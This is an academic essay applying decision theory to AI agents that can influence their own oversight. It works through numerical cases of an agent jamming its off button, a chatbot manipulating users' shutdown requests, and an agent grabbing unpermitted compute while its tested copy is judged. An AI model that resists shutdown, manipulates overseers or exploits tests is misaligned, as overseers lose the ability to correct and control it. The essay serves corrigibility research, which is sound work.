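# Whether an AI agent that influences its own oversight can treat world states as fixed

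## States, acts and the assumption that choices leave the states alone

Decision theory studies how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, when it does not know what its options will lead to. In the standard form of the theory, the agent lists its options and the states the world might be in, then weighs each possible result by its probability. This assumes that the choice does not make any of those states more or less likely, just as carrying an umbrella does not change the weather.

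The assumption is less safe for an artificial intelligence (AI) agent under human oversight. An AI agent is a software system that pursues goals by taking actions, such as running code or operating a web browser. Its overseers may leave it alone, correct it, retrain it or shut it down, and their decision (their "verdict") can depend on how the agent behaves. An agent that hides its mistakes or disables its off switch makes some verdicts less likely. So if the possible states of the world include "I am shut down", the agent's choice changes probabilities that the standard theory holds constant. How serious a problem this is depends on exactly what the theory assumes, and where.

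### Acts, states and expected utility

Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, introduces acts, states and utilities with the choice of whether to leave home and sail the Caribbean for a year. The acts are the agent's options, which here are living on the boat or staying in town. The states are ways the world might be that, together with the act, determine the outcome. Here, the boat is either seaworthy or unseaworthy. Each combination of an act and a state has an outcome, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the agent values it. Thoma assigns 200 to a year on a seaworthy boat, 20 to a year on an unseaworthy one, and 100 to life in town in either state.

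The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

EU(A) = Σ p(s) · u(A, s)

If there is an even chance that the boat is sound, sailing scores 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110 and staying scores 100, so sailing is the better choice under the theory. In this formula p(s) does not depend on A, so the chance that the boat is sound is the same number in the sums for sailing and staying.

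### Savage's framework and the sure-thing principle

Most later work either uses or reacts against the version of the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage presented in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage treated an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each state. He started from the agent's ranking of acts, without assuming any probabilities, and proved that if the ranking obeys certain axioms, the agent chooses as if it had a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome and always preferred the act with the higher expected utility. The ranking has to cover a great many acts, including, for every outcome, an act that produces it in all states. As Thoma points out, this means ranking an act that would make you very happy even if the apocalypse came tomorrow.

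Savage motivated his central axioms with the sure-thing principle, which he illustrated with a businessman deciding whether to buy a property. The businessman thinks the next presidential election matters to the decision, but he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Republican would win. He concludes that he should buy now, without waiting for the result. Savage thought hardly any other principle of decision was so readily acceptable, but he left it informal and put two exact axioms in its place (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023, *The Sure-Thing Principle*). Under the first, P2, if two acts give the same results outside some event, the agent's preference between them must not depend on what those shared results are. Under the second, P3, an agent that prefers one outcome to another must also prefer it within any event that the agent does not treat as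 negligible.

Baccelli and Hartmann prove that, if the agent's ranking is complete and transitive, each axiom amounts to a condition on reasoning case by case. The condition for P3 is simpler. It applies when the states are divided into a finite number of events and each act has a single result within each event. If one act's result is at least as good as another's in every event, the agent must rank that act at least as high. If its result is also better in some event that is not negligible, the agent must rank it higher. Choosing an act for this reason is dominance reasoning. P2 allows the same kind of argument when knowing the event would still leave some uncertainty.

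None of these axioms contains the words "and the act does not affect the event". The businessman's purchase will not swing an election, so the story never raises the point. Act-state independence, the assumption that the probability of each state is the same whichever act the agent chooses, comes in with the shape of the framework: there is one set of states, an act is a function on it, and a single probability distribution serves for every act. A line of algebra shows what this buys. Subtract the expected utility of B from that of A:

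EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ p(s) · [u(A, s) − u(B, s)]

If A does at least as well as B in every state, no bracket is negative, so A cannot come out behind whatever the probabilities are. This is the great convenience of dominance reasoning, since the agent need not know p at all. But the two sums merge into one only because the same p(s) multiplies both utilities. Suppose instead that state s has probability p_A(s) if the agent does A and p_B(s) if it does B. The difference is then

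Σ p_A(s) · [u(A, s) − u(B, s)] + Σ [p_A(s) − p_B(s)] · u(B, s)

The extra sum is what the agent gains or loses by shifting probability between states. Under act-state independence, this sum is zero. Without that assumption, it can be positive or negative and of any size, and a state-by-state comparison leaves it out.

Savage knew that states could depend on acts, and Thoma notes that his remedy was to require describing both so that they don't. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) quotes a blunter version of this restriction from the philosopher James Joyce, who wrote in 1999 that the framework makes sense only when the probabilities of the states are independent of what the decision-maker does. Similarly, the Encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory* defines a decision problem as well-formed only if the agent does not believe that she can causally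 influence which state obtains.

### Paying for the windshield

Joyce also gave an example of what goes wrong when choices affect the states. A shady character offers to protect your parked car for $10. Whether you come back to an intact windshield or a smashed one, you will wish you had kept the money. Not paying is better in both states, so by dominance reasoning you should keep the $10, even though refusing to pay makes a smashed windshield very likely.

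Some figures (not Joyce's) show the size of the mistake. Suppose a new windshield costs $300, and the chance of a smashed one is 0.9 if you refuse and 0.1 if you pay. Refusing costs $270 on average. Paying costs $10 plus an average of $30 for glass, or $40 in total. If the chance of breakage were the same for both acts, refusing would be better by exactly $10. The argument for refusing includes that $10 but omits the $240 reduction in expected damage from paying.

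The pattern is older than Joyce's car, with well-known cases in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) and a 1969 paper by Robert Nozick. Jeffrey's case concerned nuclear deterrence, and Titelbaum gives it numbers in a draft textbook chapter called *Decision Theory*. A nation is deciding whether to arm, knowing that its rival will make the same choice. War has utility −100 if both are armed and −50 if neither is; peace has utility 0 with weapons and 50 without. Disarming is therefore better by 50 whether or not there is war. But a believer in deterrence puts the chance of war at 0.1 if the nation arms and 0.8 if it disarms, which gives arming an expected utility of −10 and disarming −30. One may reject those probabilities, but showing that disarming is better in both war and peace does not refute the believer, because he claims that the choice itself changes the chance of war.

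Decision theorists disagree about which kind of dependence between acts and states undermines dominance reasoning. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by how good the world is likely to be given that the agent chooses it, and its defenders accept dominance reasoning only where the act is no evidence about the state. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it would bring about, and its defenders require only that the act have no causal influence on the state. Nozick's paper made this difference famous with a case in which the choice is evidence about a state it cannot affect. In the windshield case, both theories favor paying, because paying protects the glass and is also evidence that the glass will survive.

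### Allow or Resist

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) describes an AI agent facing a choice with the same structure. Training has gone wrong, and the agent cares only about making paperclips. It recognises that humans want to shut it down. If it picks Allow, it makes one paperclip in the first period. The humans then shut it down early with probability 0.9; otherwise it gets a second period, in which it makes two more. If it picks Resist, it gives up the first period's paperclip in order to resist, but the probability of early shutdown falls to 0.1.

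| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

Allow yields one more paperclip than Resist in each column. Suppose early shutdown had the same probability q under both acts. Allow would then have an expected value of q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q paperclips and Resist 2(1 − q) = 2 − 2q, so Allow would lead by exactly 1 at every value of q. With the actual probabilities, Resist leads by 0.6. In the two sums above, Allow gains 1 from being better in each state and loses 1.6 from making the better state less likely. Resist has the higher expectation whenever it lowers the chance of early shutdown by more than 0.5, and here it lowers it by 0.8. An agent that could lower that chance by less than 0.5 would allow shutdown for purely selfish reasons.

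Heading those columns with shutdown was a modelling decision. The word "state" can be confusing here because in machine learning it usually means the condition of the agent's environment at a moment, which includes being switched off. In decision theory, a state is a way the world could be, for all the agent knows, and Thornley is careful to keep the two senses apart. He describes Allow and Resist as lotteries, meaning probability distributions over the agent's possible careers, and these can be specified without states. Someone who still wanted states could treat the time of shutdown as part of the outcome and define the states by whatever makes shutdown come early or late, in the spirit of Savage's remedy.

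### What might be held fixed

An agent might treat some causes of an overseer's verdict as fixed and not others. These causes include the rule the overseer uses to reach the verdict, such as "shut the agent down if the audit turns up deception", and the facts the overseer is trying to learn, such as whether the agent deceived anyone or whether it has the goals its developers meant to give it.

Treating the facts as fixed is usually accurate. By the time the agent considers forging a log, the deception that the log would reveal has either happened or not, and forgery will not undo it. The forgery changes the overseer's verdict by changing the evidence, while the overseer's decision rule stays the same. There are exceptions, such as when the overseer is trying to find out what users want and the agent can influence what they want.

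The rule is more exposed, since an agent may be able to talk its overseer into a laxer one. Even if it can't, a fixed rule offers little protection. Using Thornley's numbers, suppose the overseer presses the off button nine times in ten whatever the agent does, and Resist jams eight presses out of nine. The rule is then the same under both acts, but early shutdown still has probability 0.9 under Allow and 0.1 under Resist. An agent that correctly believes it can't influence the rule still stands to gain 0.6 of a paperclip by jamming the button.

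The agent's choice reverses only when it treats the verdict as fixed, which for this agent means making a mistake, or at least leaving out something it knows. So "the agent treats the world as fixed" can mean that the agent sensibly takes as given the facts its choice can't affect. It can also mean that the agent overlooks its power to change other facts, which is the contentious reading.

### Three versions of the question

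Thoma distinguishes several uses of decision theory: guiding one's own choices, judging whether a choice was rational, and predicting or making sense of what others do. With AI, decision theory can also be used to design the agent that makes the choices. Whether an agent that influences its oversight can treat states as fixed may therefore have different answers for someone describing the agent, someone judging its rationality and someone designing it.

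The descriptive question is whether such agents in fact choose as if their conduct made no difference to the verdict, and whether an observer could fit their choices into a framework like Savage's. Whether trained systems behave this way is a matter for experiment. On the observer's problem, Baccelli thinks theorists have been too quick to see a conflict between this kind of influence and Savage's framework. He considers a manager who bets on whether her employee will be promoted. She can influence the promotion, and the observer sees only her bets. Economists call this moral hazard. Her bets will typically violate P2, so Savage's own model does not fit them, but a different model within his framework does in at least one simple form of the case. Baccelli reads Joyce's restriction as mainly a claim about which decisions are rational, and on that reading Baccelli's result does not undermine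 it.

That claim belongs to the normative version, which asks whether it would be rational for the agent to treat the verdict as fixed when it knows otherwise. The major schools agree that it would not be, but they differ on the remedy. Savage would have the agent redescribe its problem until the states no longer depend on the act. Jeffrey, the founder of EDT, kept the dependent states and weighted each outcome by the probability of the state given the act. Titelbaum counts this as an advantage because an agent may be unable to find independent states. Causal theorists, including Allan Gibbard, William Harper, Brian Skyrms and David Lewis, consider what the act influences. Lewis did this with states called dependency hypotheses, which already specify the outcome each act would bring about. Under all of these remedies, Thornley's paperclip-maker should resist, because they take its goal as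 given and 1.8 is better than 1.2 by that goal.

The design version of the question is whether developers could build an agent that chooses as if the verdict were fixed, and whether they should want to. They have a motive, since they would like agents to be corrigible, meaning not disposed to resist correction, retraining or shutdown by those entitled to order it. Thornley, who considers only shutdown, answers yes. His approach, which he calls constructive decision theory, is to take simple formal conditions of the kind Savage used and train agents to satisfy them. The agents he wants would act roughly like expected utility maximizers that were certain they could not affect the probability of shutdown at any moment, and they would pick Allow.

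This looks like designing an agent to make the windshield mistake. Thornley answers that refusing to pay is foolish only because you would rather be $10 poorer with an intact windshield than have the $10 and a smashed one. The agent he proposes has no matching preference for a long career with two paperclips over a short one with one, because it is neutral about when shutdown comes. If that is right, the agent has not miscounted anything. But Thornley has rejected adding up expected paperclips across careers of different lengths, and the figures of 1.2 and 1.8 depend on doing so. A critic could reply that an agent without such preferences is irrational for some other reason. Thornley responds to one complaint of this kind, about agents that stick to a plan because of what happened earlier, by saying that whether the agent is irrational in that sense matters little to the designer, as long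 as it can be built.

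## Letting the probability of oversight depend on the choice

The standard formula evaluates Allow and Resist incorrectly because it uses the same probability of early shutdown for both. Evidential theorists correct this by letting the probabilities of early and late shutdown vary with the act, while causal theorists keep one set of probabilities and choose different states. Both methods give the same answer for the paperclip-maker, but they depend on different assumptions, several of which critics have disputed.

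### Conditioning on the act

EDT uses the formula that Jeffrey proposed:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A, S)

Here P(S | A) is the probability of state S given that the agent chooses A. For the paperclip-maker, early shutdown has probability 0.9 given Allow and 0.1 given Resist, so

V(Allow) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

V(Resist) = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

and the agent resists. Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, points out a convenient feature of the formula, which is that it holds however one divides up the possibilities, as long as the conditional probabilities exist. The agent could sort its possible futures by when shutdown comes, by whether its resistance works or by how many paperclips it makes, and V would come out the same.

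The standard formula gives each state the same probability whichever act the agent chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an extreme case, due to Lewis, in which every state is a set of equally good worlds. For the paperclip-maker, the states would be "I make no paperclips", "I make one" and so on. Each state already fixes how many paperclips the agent makes, so all acts are equally good within a state. If the probabilities of the states don't vary with the act either, all acts score the same.

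The objection to EDT is that conditional probability measures how strongly an act is evidence for a state, not whether the act influences that state. If you toss a coin of unknown bias and get heads, heads becomes more likely on the next toss, but the first toss did not affect the second. Similarly, an act can be a sign of a good state without helping to produce it.

### States that the choice leaves alone

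CDT, in the form Lewis gave it, uses the formula

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K)

Like the standard formula, this one gives each state a single probability whatever the act, but here each state K is one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis fully specifies how the agent's present choice would affect whatever matters to it. The paperclip-maker's output depends on its act and on when shutdown comes. Each hypothesis therefore specifies whether shutdown would come early or late under Allow, and whether it would come early or late under Resist, which makes four hypotheses.

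| Dependency hypothesis | Probability | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early shutdown under both acts | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Late shutdown under both acts | 0.1 | 3 | 2 |
| Early if Allow, late if Resist | 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
| Late if Allow, early if Resist | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Expected paperclips | | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The sum for Allow is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, and the sum for Resist is 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8. EDT gave the same totals, but Allow no longer dominates. It is better by one paperclip when the act makes no difference to shutdown, and worse by one when resistance works, which is by far the most likely case. Dominance reasoning is safe with these states, but it doesn't favor either act.

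The agent can also correctly treat these states as fixed, because the act it chooses doesn't affect whether the humans would press the button or whether resistance would stop them. So for the causal theorist, an agent that influences its own oversight can treat world states as fixed, provided the states are redescribed in this way. This shouldn't reassure the overseer, because the agent holds fixed how the verdict depends on its conduct and then exploits that dependence.

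The original case included only two numbers, the chance of early shutdown under each act, and these don't determine all four probabilities. If resistance has probability x of backfiring (shutdown is late if Allow, early if Resist), then the rows for "early under both" and "late under both" must each have probability 0.1 − x, and the row where resistance works must have probability 0.8 + x. Any x from 0 to 0.1 fits. The agent doesn't need to know x, because it cancels out of both totals.

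It is easy to see when the two theories must agree. Since Jeffrey's formula works for any division of the possibilities, apply it to the dependency hypotheses:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(A, K)

The only difference from U(A) is that P(K | A) replaces P(K). These probabilities are equal if choosing the act is no evidence about which hypothesis is true. When an agent decides to jam a button, its decision is normally no evidence about how good the jammer is, so an evidential and a causal agent with the same goal will both jam it. They can choose differently in cases like Newcomb's problem, where someone has already acted on a prediction of the choice.

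### Shutdown as a causal model

Computer scientists have a notation that does the work of dependency hypotheses. A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each, showing how it depends on the others. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, add decisions and utilities to such a model in order to describe shutdown. Their example is a highly competent chatbot trained to keep people talking. It can manipulate the user before the user decides whether to ask for shutdown, and afterwards it can obey or disobey. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives the equations:

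- L is 1 if the user values the conversation and 0 if not, with probability ½ each.
- M is the chatbot's first decision, 1 if it manipulates and 0 if it doesn't.
- H is the user's request, 1 to carry on and 0 to shut down. H equals L if M is 0, and the opposite of L if M is 1.
- O is the chatbot's second decision, and S equals O, with 0 meaning shutdown.
- The user's utility is S × (2L − 1), which is 1 for a welcome conversation, −1 for an unwelcome one and 0 after shutdown.

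The dependency hypotheses are the two values of L. If L is 0, the user will ask for shutdown unless the chatbot manipulates them. If L is 1, the user will ask for shutdown only if the chatbot manipulates them. The chatbot's decision doesn't affect L. In general, models of this type have background variables whose probabilities don't depend on the agent, and equations that determine everything else from those variables and the agent's decisions. A complete setting of the background variables therefore determines what would happen under each decision.

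If a chatbot leaves the user alone and obeys, the expected utility is ½. If it manipulates the user and then obeys, it keeps talking to exactly the people who wanted to leave, and the expected utility is −½. Manipulation reverses every user's request, but the probability of a shutdown request is ½ in both cases. So act-state independence can hold even when the agent completely controls the verdict. An auditor who looked only at how often users asked for shutdown would not detect the manipulation.

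This depends on the fair coin. Suppose only one user in ten values the conversation. The probability of a shutdown request is then 0.9 without manipulation and 0.1 with it, the same as for Allow and Resist. This is the case x = 0.1 in the earlier table, where manipulation works with probability 0.9 and backfires with probability 0.1. With the paperclip payoffs, the totals would again be 1.2 and 1.8.

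The chatbot can also score ½ by manipulating the user, working out from the distorted request what the user really wanted, and doing the opposite of what the request says. Carey and Everitt do not count this as human control, even though the user does just as well on average. If the user came to care only about the chatbot doing as it is told, this policy would give −1. Their own standard, "shutdown instructability", has three parts. The agent must shut down whenever the human asks, even if the human would not normally have made that request. It must ensure that the human asks whenever stopping would be better in expectation than carrying on. And shutting it down must leave the human with an expected utility of at least zero, so that it can't protect itself by becoming indispensable. A causal model makes it possible to state such conditions exactly, but whether an agent would meet them depends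 on its goals, and the paperclip-maker would not meet them.

### Is there a fact about what the overseer would have done?

The four-row table assumes that, for each act, there is a fact about whether the humans would shut the agent down early, but there may not always be one. Suppose the agent deleted a log, and a tired reviewer who read it might or might not have shut the agent down. It is not obvious that there is a correct answer about what the reviewer would have done.

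This matters to the simplest version of CDT, which Robert Stalnaker suggested and Gibbard and Harper developed. It weights each outcome by the probability of the counterfactual "if I were to do A, the outcome would be O". In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow shows how it can fail. Someone offers you a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false. You give each a probability of zero, so betting has an expected utility of zero, and the theory permits you to take a bet that is certain to lose at least $99. Similarly, if there were no facts about what the overseer would do, all four rows of the table would have probability zero and both acts would have an expected utility of zero.

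Lewis agreed that such facts can be missing, and retreated to chances. His dependency hypotheses specify how likely each result would be if the agent chose each act. Skyrms reached much the same place by a different route. His hypotheses describe the factors outside the agent's influence, and his formula averages over whatever the agent might influence:

U(A) = Σ P(K) · Σ P(S | A, K) · u(A, S)

The paperclip-maker then needs only one hypothesis, that early shutdown has a chance of 0.9 under Allow and 0.1 under Resist. The hypothesis doesn't have to specify what a particular reviewer would have done on a particular day. If the paperclip-maker is certain of it, the inner sum is 1.2 for Allow and 1.8 for Resist.

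Joyce doubted even that an outcome always has a definite chance under an act. He required only that the agent's probability for the outcome under the act be at least the chance the agent expects the outcome would have, and at most one minus the chance it expects the outcome's absence would have. Suppose the paperclip-maker is 90% sure that early shutdown has a definite chance of 0.1 under Resist, and otherwise thinks there is no fact of the matter. Its probability for early shutdown under Resist must then lie between 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Resisting is therefore worth between 1.62 and 1.82 paperclips, still well above the 1.2 for Allow. If the chance under Allow is definite, Resist is sure to stay ahead as long as the agent is more than two-thirds confident that there is a definite chance under Resist.

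So the premise is doubtful as first stated, but the repair does not need it. Lewis himself, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), thought that the rival versions were closer than they looked, and Gallow proves that they give the same values when there are definite facts about outcomes or chances and a few technical conditions hold. Software oversight raises less difficulty than human oversight, because a monitor that applies a fixed rule gives a definite result for any possible log, and a monitor that samples logs at random has a definite chance of selecting any given log.

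### What happens to Savage's theorem

Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. With four dependency hypotheses and four possible outputs, from zero to three paperclips, there are 4⁴ = 256 such assignments, and the agent can choose only two of them.

Thoma's example of happiness during the apocalypse showed that some of Savage's acts are far-fetched. Dependency hypotheses worsen this problem because they already specify what the available acts would produce. For example, one of Savage's acts yields three paperclips in every state. But in the state "early shutdown under both acts", Allow produces one paperclip and Resist none, so nothing the agent can do produces three. Adding a third option that did would make the old hypotheses incomplete, since each would also have to specify what that option produces. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories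 of Decision under Uncertainty* calls acts that conflict with a state's content "incoherent acts". It examines three ways of handling them and finds that each restricts what experimenters can learn about a person's beliefs from their choices.

Savage's theorem therefore doesn't carry over intact. Causal theorists needn't worry much about this, because they have theorems of their own. Armendt adapted results by Peter Fishburn to Skyrms's theory. He set out conditions on preferences and proved that any agent whose preferences meet them acts as if it were maximizing Skyrms's formula, with a single probability function and a utility function that is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. Joyce later proved a more general theorem that applies to either CDT or EDT, depending on how one interprets the probabilities.

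One can also question how much justification such theorems ever provided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has seen evidence that a coin lands heads 40% of the time but, being confused about betting, bets as if the figure were 60%. A theorem that derives probabilities from preferences would assign this person a 60% degree of belief in heads. If an agent's probabilities are its actual degrees of belief, the formula for U(A) doesn't need a theorem to supply them. But an observer who wants to find out how likely an agent thinks it is that resistance would work can't offer it every bet that Savage's method requires, because some of the bets make no sense.

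### Where the agent ends and its states begin

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant raise a deeper objection, that CDT needs a line between the agent and the world it acts on. They argue that the usual models place the agent outside its world, like someone playing a video game who can act on it only through a controller. A real agent is part of the world. People can copy or edit it, and it may be able to predict its own behavior by reasoning about its own code.

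Dependency hypotheses run into a problem when an agent can predict its own choice. Suppose the paperclip-maker is a deterministic program that will output Resist when it faces this choice. Given its code, it cannot output Allow, much as a working calculator cannot return 5 for 2 + 2. In Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, "if A were the case, C would be" is true for every C when A is impossible. "If I were to allow shutdown, I would make a million paperclips" and "If I were to allow shutdown, I would make none" would therefore both be true.

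The usual reply is to leave the agent's decision open when building the model. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) does this explicitly. Its models give a probability distribution for each variable given its causes, except for decisions, which come from outside the model. One can then set the decision to Allow, work out what follows, and do the same for Resist, without asking how the agent's code could have produced either. This is a sensible way to evaluate options, but it assumes somebody has already identified the decision.

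Whether an agent has an incentive to influence its situation can depend on which part of the system the analyst treats as the agent. Carey gives an example, for which he thanks Paul Christiano, of a Q-learner, a program that learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the agent is the whole program and its goal is reward, it can have an incentive to shape the situation it will face next. If the agent is only the component that picks the action, it has no such incentive, and its influence on the next situation is a side effect. Both descriptions fit the same system, so an analyst could remove a worrying incentive from the diagram without changing the system at all. As Carey says, the side effect might be just as harmful.

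The embedded-agency objection has little force for the paperclip-maker, because the button and the means of jamming it are outside the program on any reasonable view, so the four rows stay the same. It has more force when the agent can spread, for instance by copying itself to another server before the humans press the button. Carey and Everitt cover that case by definition, since in their model shutdown occurs only if the system and any subagents it has created have stopped. Retraining is harder to handle this way because it changes the program that makes the decisions, so the agent's boundary and the overseer's verdict are no longer separate matters. The objection shows that redescribing the states requires a judgment about what the agent is that no formula supplies.

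### Probabilities for one's own acts

EDT has its own problem because it relies on P(S | A), which is usually defined as P(S and A) divided by P(A). The agent therefore needs a probability for its own act. If it is certain that it will resist, P(Allow) is zero and V(Allow) is undefined. An agent that could predict itself perfectly would be unable to evaluate the option it was going to reject.

Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, hold that an agent should not assign probabilities to the acts it is choosing between, because what it will do is still to be settled while it deliberates. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. He directed the objection at both Joyce's CDT and Jeffrey's EDT, because both allow a deliberating agent to have such probabilities.

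Joyce replied that CDT doesn't need probabilities for the agent's own acts, but that they are legitimate anyway. Part of the case against them relies on measuring degrees of belief by bets. A bet on your own act can give you a reason to perform it, and so change the belief it was supposed to measure. If the paperclip-maker is offered one extra paperclip for allowing shutdown, the value of Allow rises from 1.2 to 2.2 and exceeds that of Resist. But a liquid has a temperature even when a cold thermometer cools it, and the failure of betting as a measure likewise doesn't show that the agent has no belief to measure.

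Joyce also argued that an agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her own acts to the evidence from her past, because her decision is itself evidence about what she will do. An AI agent that allowed shutdown in 99 of 100 recorded runs would not have to begin deliberating 99% sure that it will allow shutdown again. This answers the complaint that prediction leaves no room for choice. It doesn't help EDT with an agent that is certain of what it will do, unless the evidential theorist takes conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios of unconditional probabilities.

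CDT's advantage here depends on the version. Gibbard and Harper use the probability of a counterfactual, which requires no probability for the act. Lewis's formula is less clearly exempt because, as Gallow presents it, it also involves conditioning on the act. The value of an act together with a dependency hypothesis is an average over possible worlds, weighted by their probability given both. The issue doesn't arise in the four-row table, where the act and the hypothesis together determine the number of paperclips, so there is nothing to average. A causal agent can therefore compare 1.2 with 1.8 without assigning a probability to either act.

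## Overseers who predict, test or read the agent

EDT and CDT agree that the paperclip-maker should jam the off button. They can disagree when the overseers decide before the agent acts. Developers can copy an AI agent and test the copy, or study the agent's code and predict what it will do. If they decide on that basis, nothing the agent does afterwards will change their decision. But its behavior may still be good evidence of what they decided, because an agent and its copy tend to behave alike.

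### Newcomb's problem and the tested copy

Philosophers know this pattern from Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick published in 1969. You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, or left the box empty if it expected you to take both.

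Your choice can't affect what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever it holds, so CDT recommends taking both. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz calculates the expected payoffs for someone who is 95% confident in the prediction. Taking only the opaque box is worth 0.95 × £1,000,000 = £950,000, and taking both is worth 0.05 × £1,001,000 + 0.95 × £1,000 = £51,000.

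People seldom meet predictors this good, but AI systems might, because others can duplicate or inspect their code and weights, as MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. Suppose the overseers copied the paperclip-maker last night and gave the copy a chance to grab computing power it had no permission to use. They then set a timer to shut the original down early or late, based mostly on what the copy did. This morning the original gets the same chance, and it cannot reach the timer. Grabbing the computing power yields one more paperclip than complying, whether the timer is set early or late.

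| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Value under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 1 (probability 0.1) | 3 (probability 0.9) | 2.8 |
| Grab | 2 (probability 0.9) | 4 (probability 0.1) | 2.2 |

The probabilities in the table are conditional on the act. EDT uses them and favors Comply, which has an expected value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8, over Grab, which has 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2. CDT uses the same probability q that the timer is set early for both acts. Comply is then worth 3 − 2q and Grab 4 − 2q, so CDT favors Grab by 1 for every value of q.

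Unlike Resist, Grab has no effect on the chance of early shutdown. The causal theorist can therefore treat the verdict as a fixed state without redescribing anything, and this leads the agent to misbehave. An agent built to choose as if its oversight were fixed would pick Allow over Resist, as its developers want, but it would also pick Grab over Comply.

The evidential agent behaves well only if the test is accurate enough. If the timer matches the agent's act with probability a, Comply is worth 1 + 2a and Grab is worth 4 − 2a, so EDT favors complying only if a is above 0.75.

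### What each side can say

The best argument for grabbing is that a friend who knew more than you would advise it. Suppose an engineer has seen the timer and wants the agent to make as many paperclips as possible. She will advise the agent to grab whether the timer is set early, since 2 is better than 1, or late, since 4 is better than 3. The agent knows what she would say without hearing it, and it seems odd to reject advice from a better-informed friend.

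EDT also has an awkward consequence, which Schwarz credits to Skyrms. Suppose someone offers to show the agent the timer before it chooses. Once it has looked, its act is no further evidence about the timer, so it will grab no matter what the timer shows, and it can foresee this. If the test is just as good a guide to what the agent does after looking, then looking is worth 2.2 paperclips and not looking 2.8, so an evidential agent would give up as much as 0.6 of a paperclip to avoid finding out when it will be shut down.

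The best argument for complying is that compliant agents do better, averaging 2.8 paperclips while the others average 2.2. This argument is known as "Why ain'cha rich?" *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) makes a version of it, objecting that CDT prescribes low-scoring acts in a broad class of problems where high scores are possible. Causal theorists reply that compliant agents do better because most of them had late timers, which their compliance didn't cause. Schwarz compares them to business-class passengers, who are richer on average than economy passengers, although buying the ticket didn't make them rich. Among agents with the same timer setting, those that grab always get one more paperclip than those that comply.

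This reply is a strong defense of the act, but it doesn't change the averages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise in which a causal theorist can accept that it is rational to develop a disposition to take one box, if you can do so before the prediction, but still hold that taking one box is irrational. Before the overseers made their copy, the paperclip-maker could have affected the copy's behavior by binding itself to comply, and a causal agent that expected otherwise to grab would have given up to 0.6 of a paperclip to do so. After the copying, it no longer has this reason to bind itself. Developers choose an agent's dispositions before anyone tests it, so they can agree with the causal theorist about the act and still want an agent that complies.

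Some evidential theorists deny that the two theories disagree. Ellery Eells argued that an agent's beliefs and desires cause both its choice and the prediction. An agent that knows its beliefs and desires already has the evidence they provide about the prediction, so its choice adds no further evidence. If the paperclip-maker notices a strong inclination to grab, it can infer that the copy probably had the same inclination and that the timer is probably set early. Complying despite the inclination would not make an early timer less likely, so EDT would also favor Grab by 1.

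Philosophers call this the tickle defense, and it assumes that the agent knows itself well. Paul Horwich objected that an agent may know what it believes and wants without knowing how these produce its choice. Simon Huttegger, who recently developed the defense further, accepts that the theories may still disagree when the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. Overseers who have run a thousand copies of an agent could well be in that position.

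### Choosing a policy

A third group of theorists think the agent should evaluate its policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation it might face. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes the best-known version. A causal agent asks what would happen if its body behaved differently, whereas an agent using functional decision theory (FDT) asks what would happen if its decision function, treated as a mathematical object, had a different output. The copy computes the same function, so if the output were Comply, the copy would most likely have complied too. FDT therefore scores the acts 2.8 and 2.2 and recommends complying.

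FDT and EDT differ when the agent can see the timer. Suppose the overseers set the timer late if they predict that the agent would comply on seeing a late timer, and early otherwise, and that they are right nine times in ten. An agent that sees a late timer gets 4 paperclips by grabbing or 3 by complying. CDT and EDT both recommend grabbing, because nothing the agent does is now evidence about the timer. FDT is "updateless", which means that the agent picks its policy without first conditioning on what it has observed. Complying on a late timer and grabbing on an early one averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 paperclips, while always grabbing averages 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2, so FDT recommends complying on a late timer.

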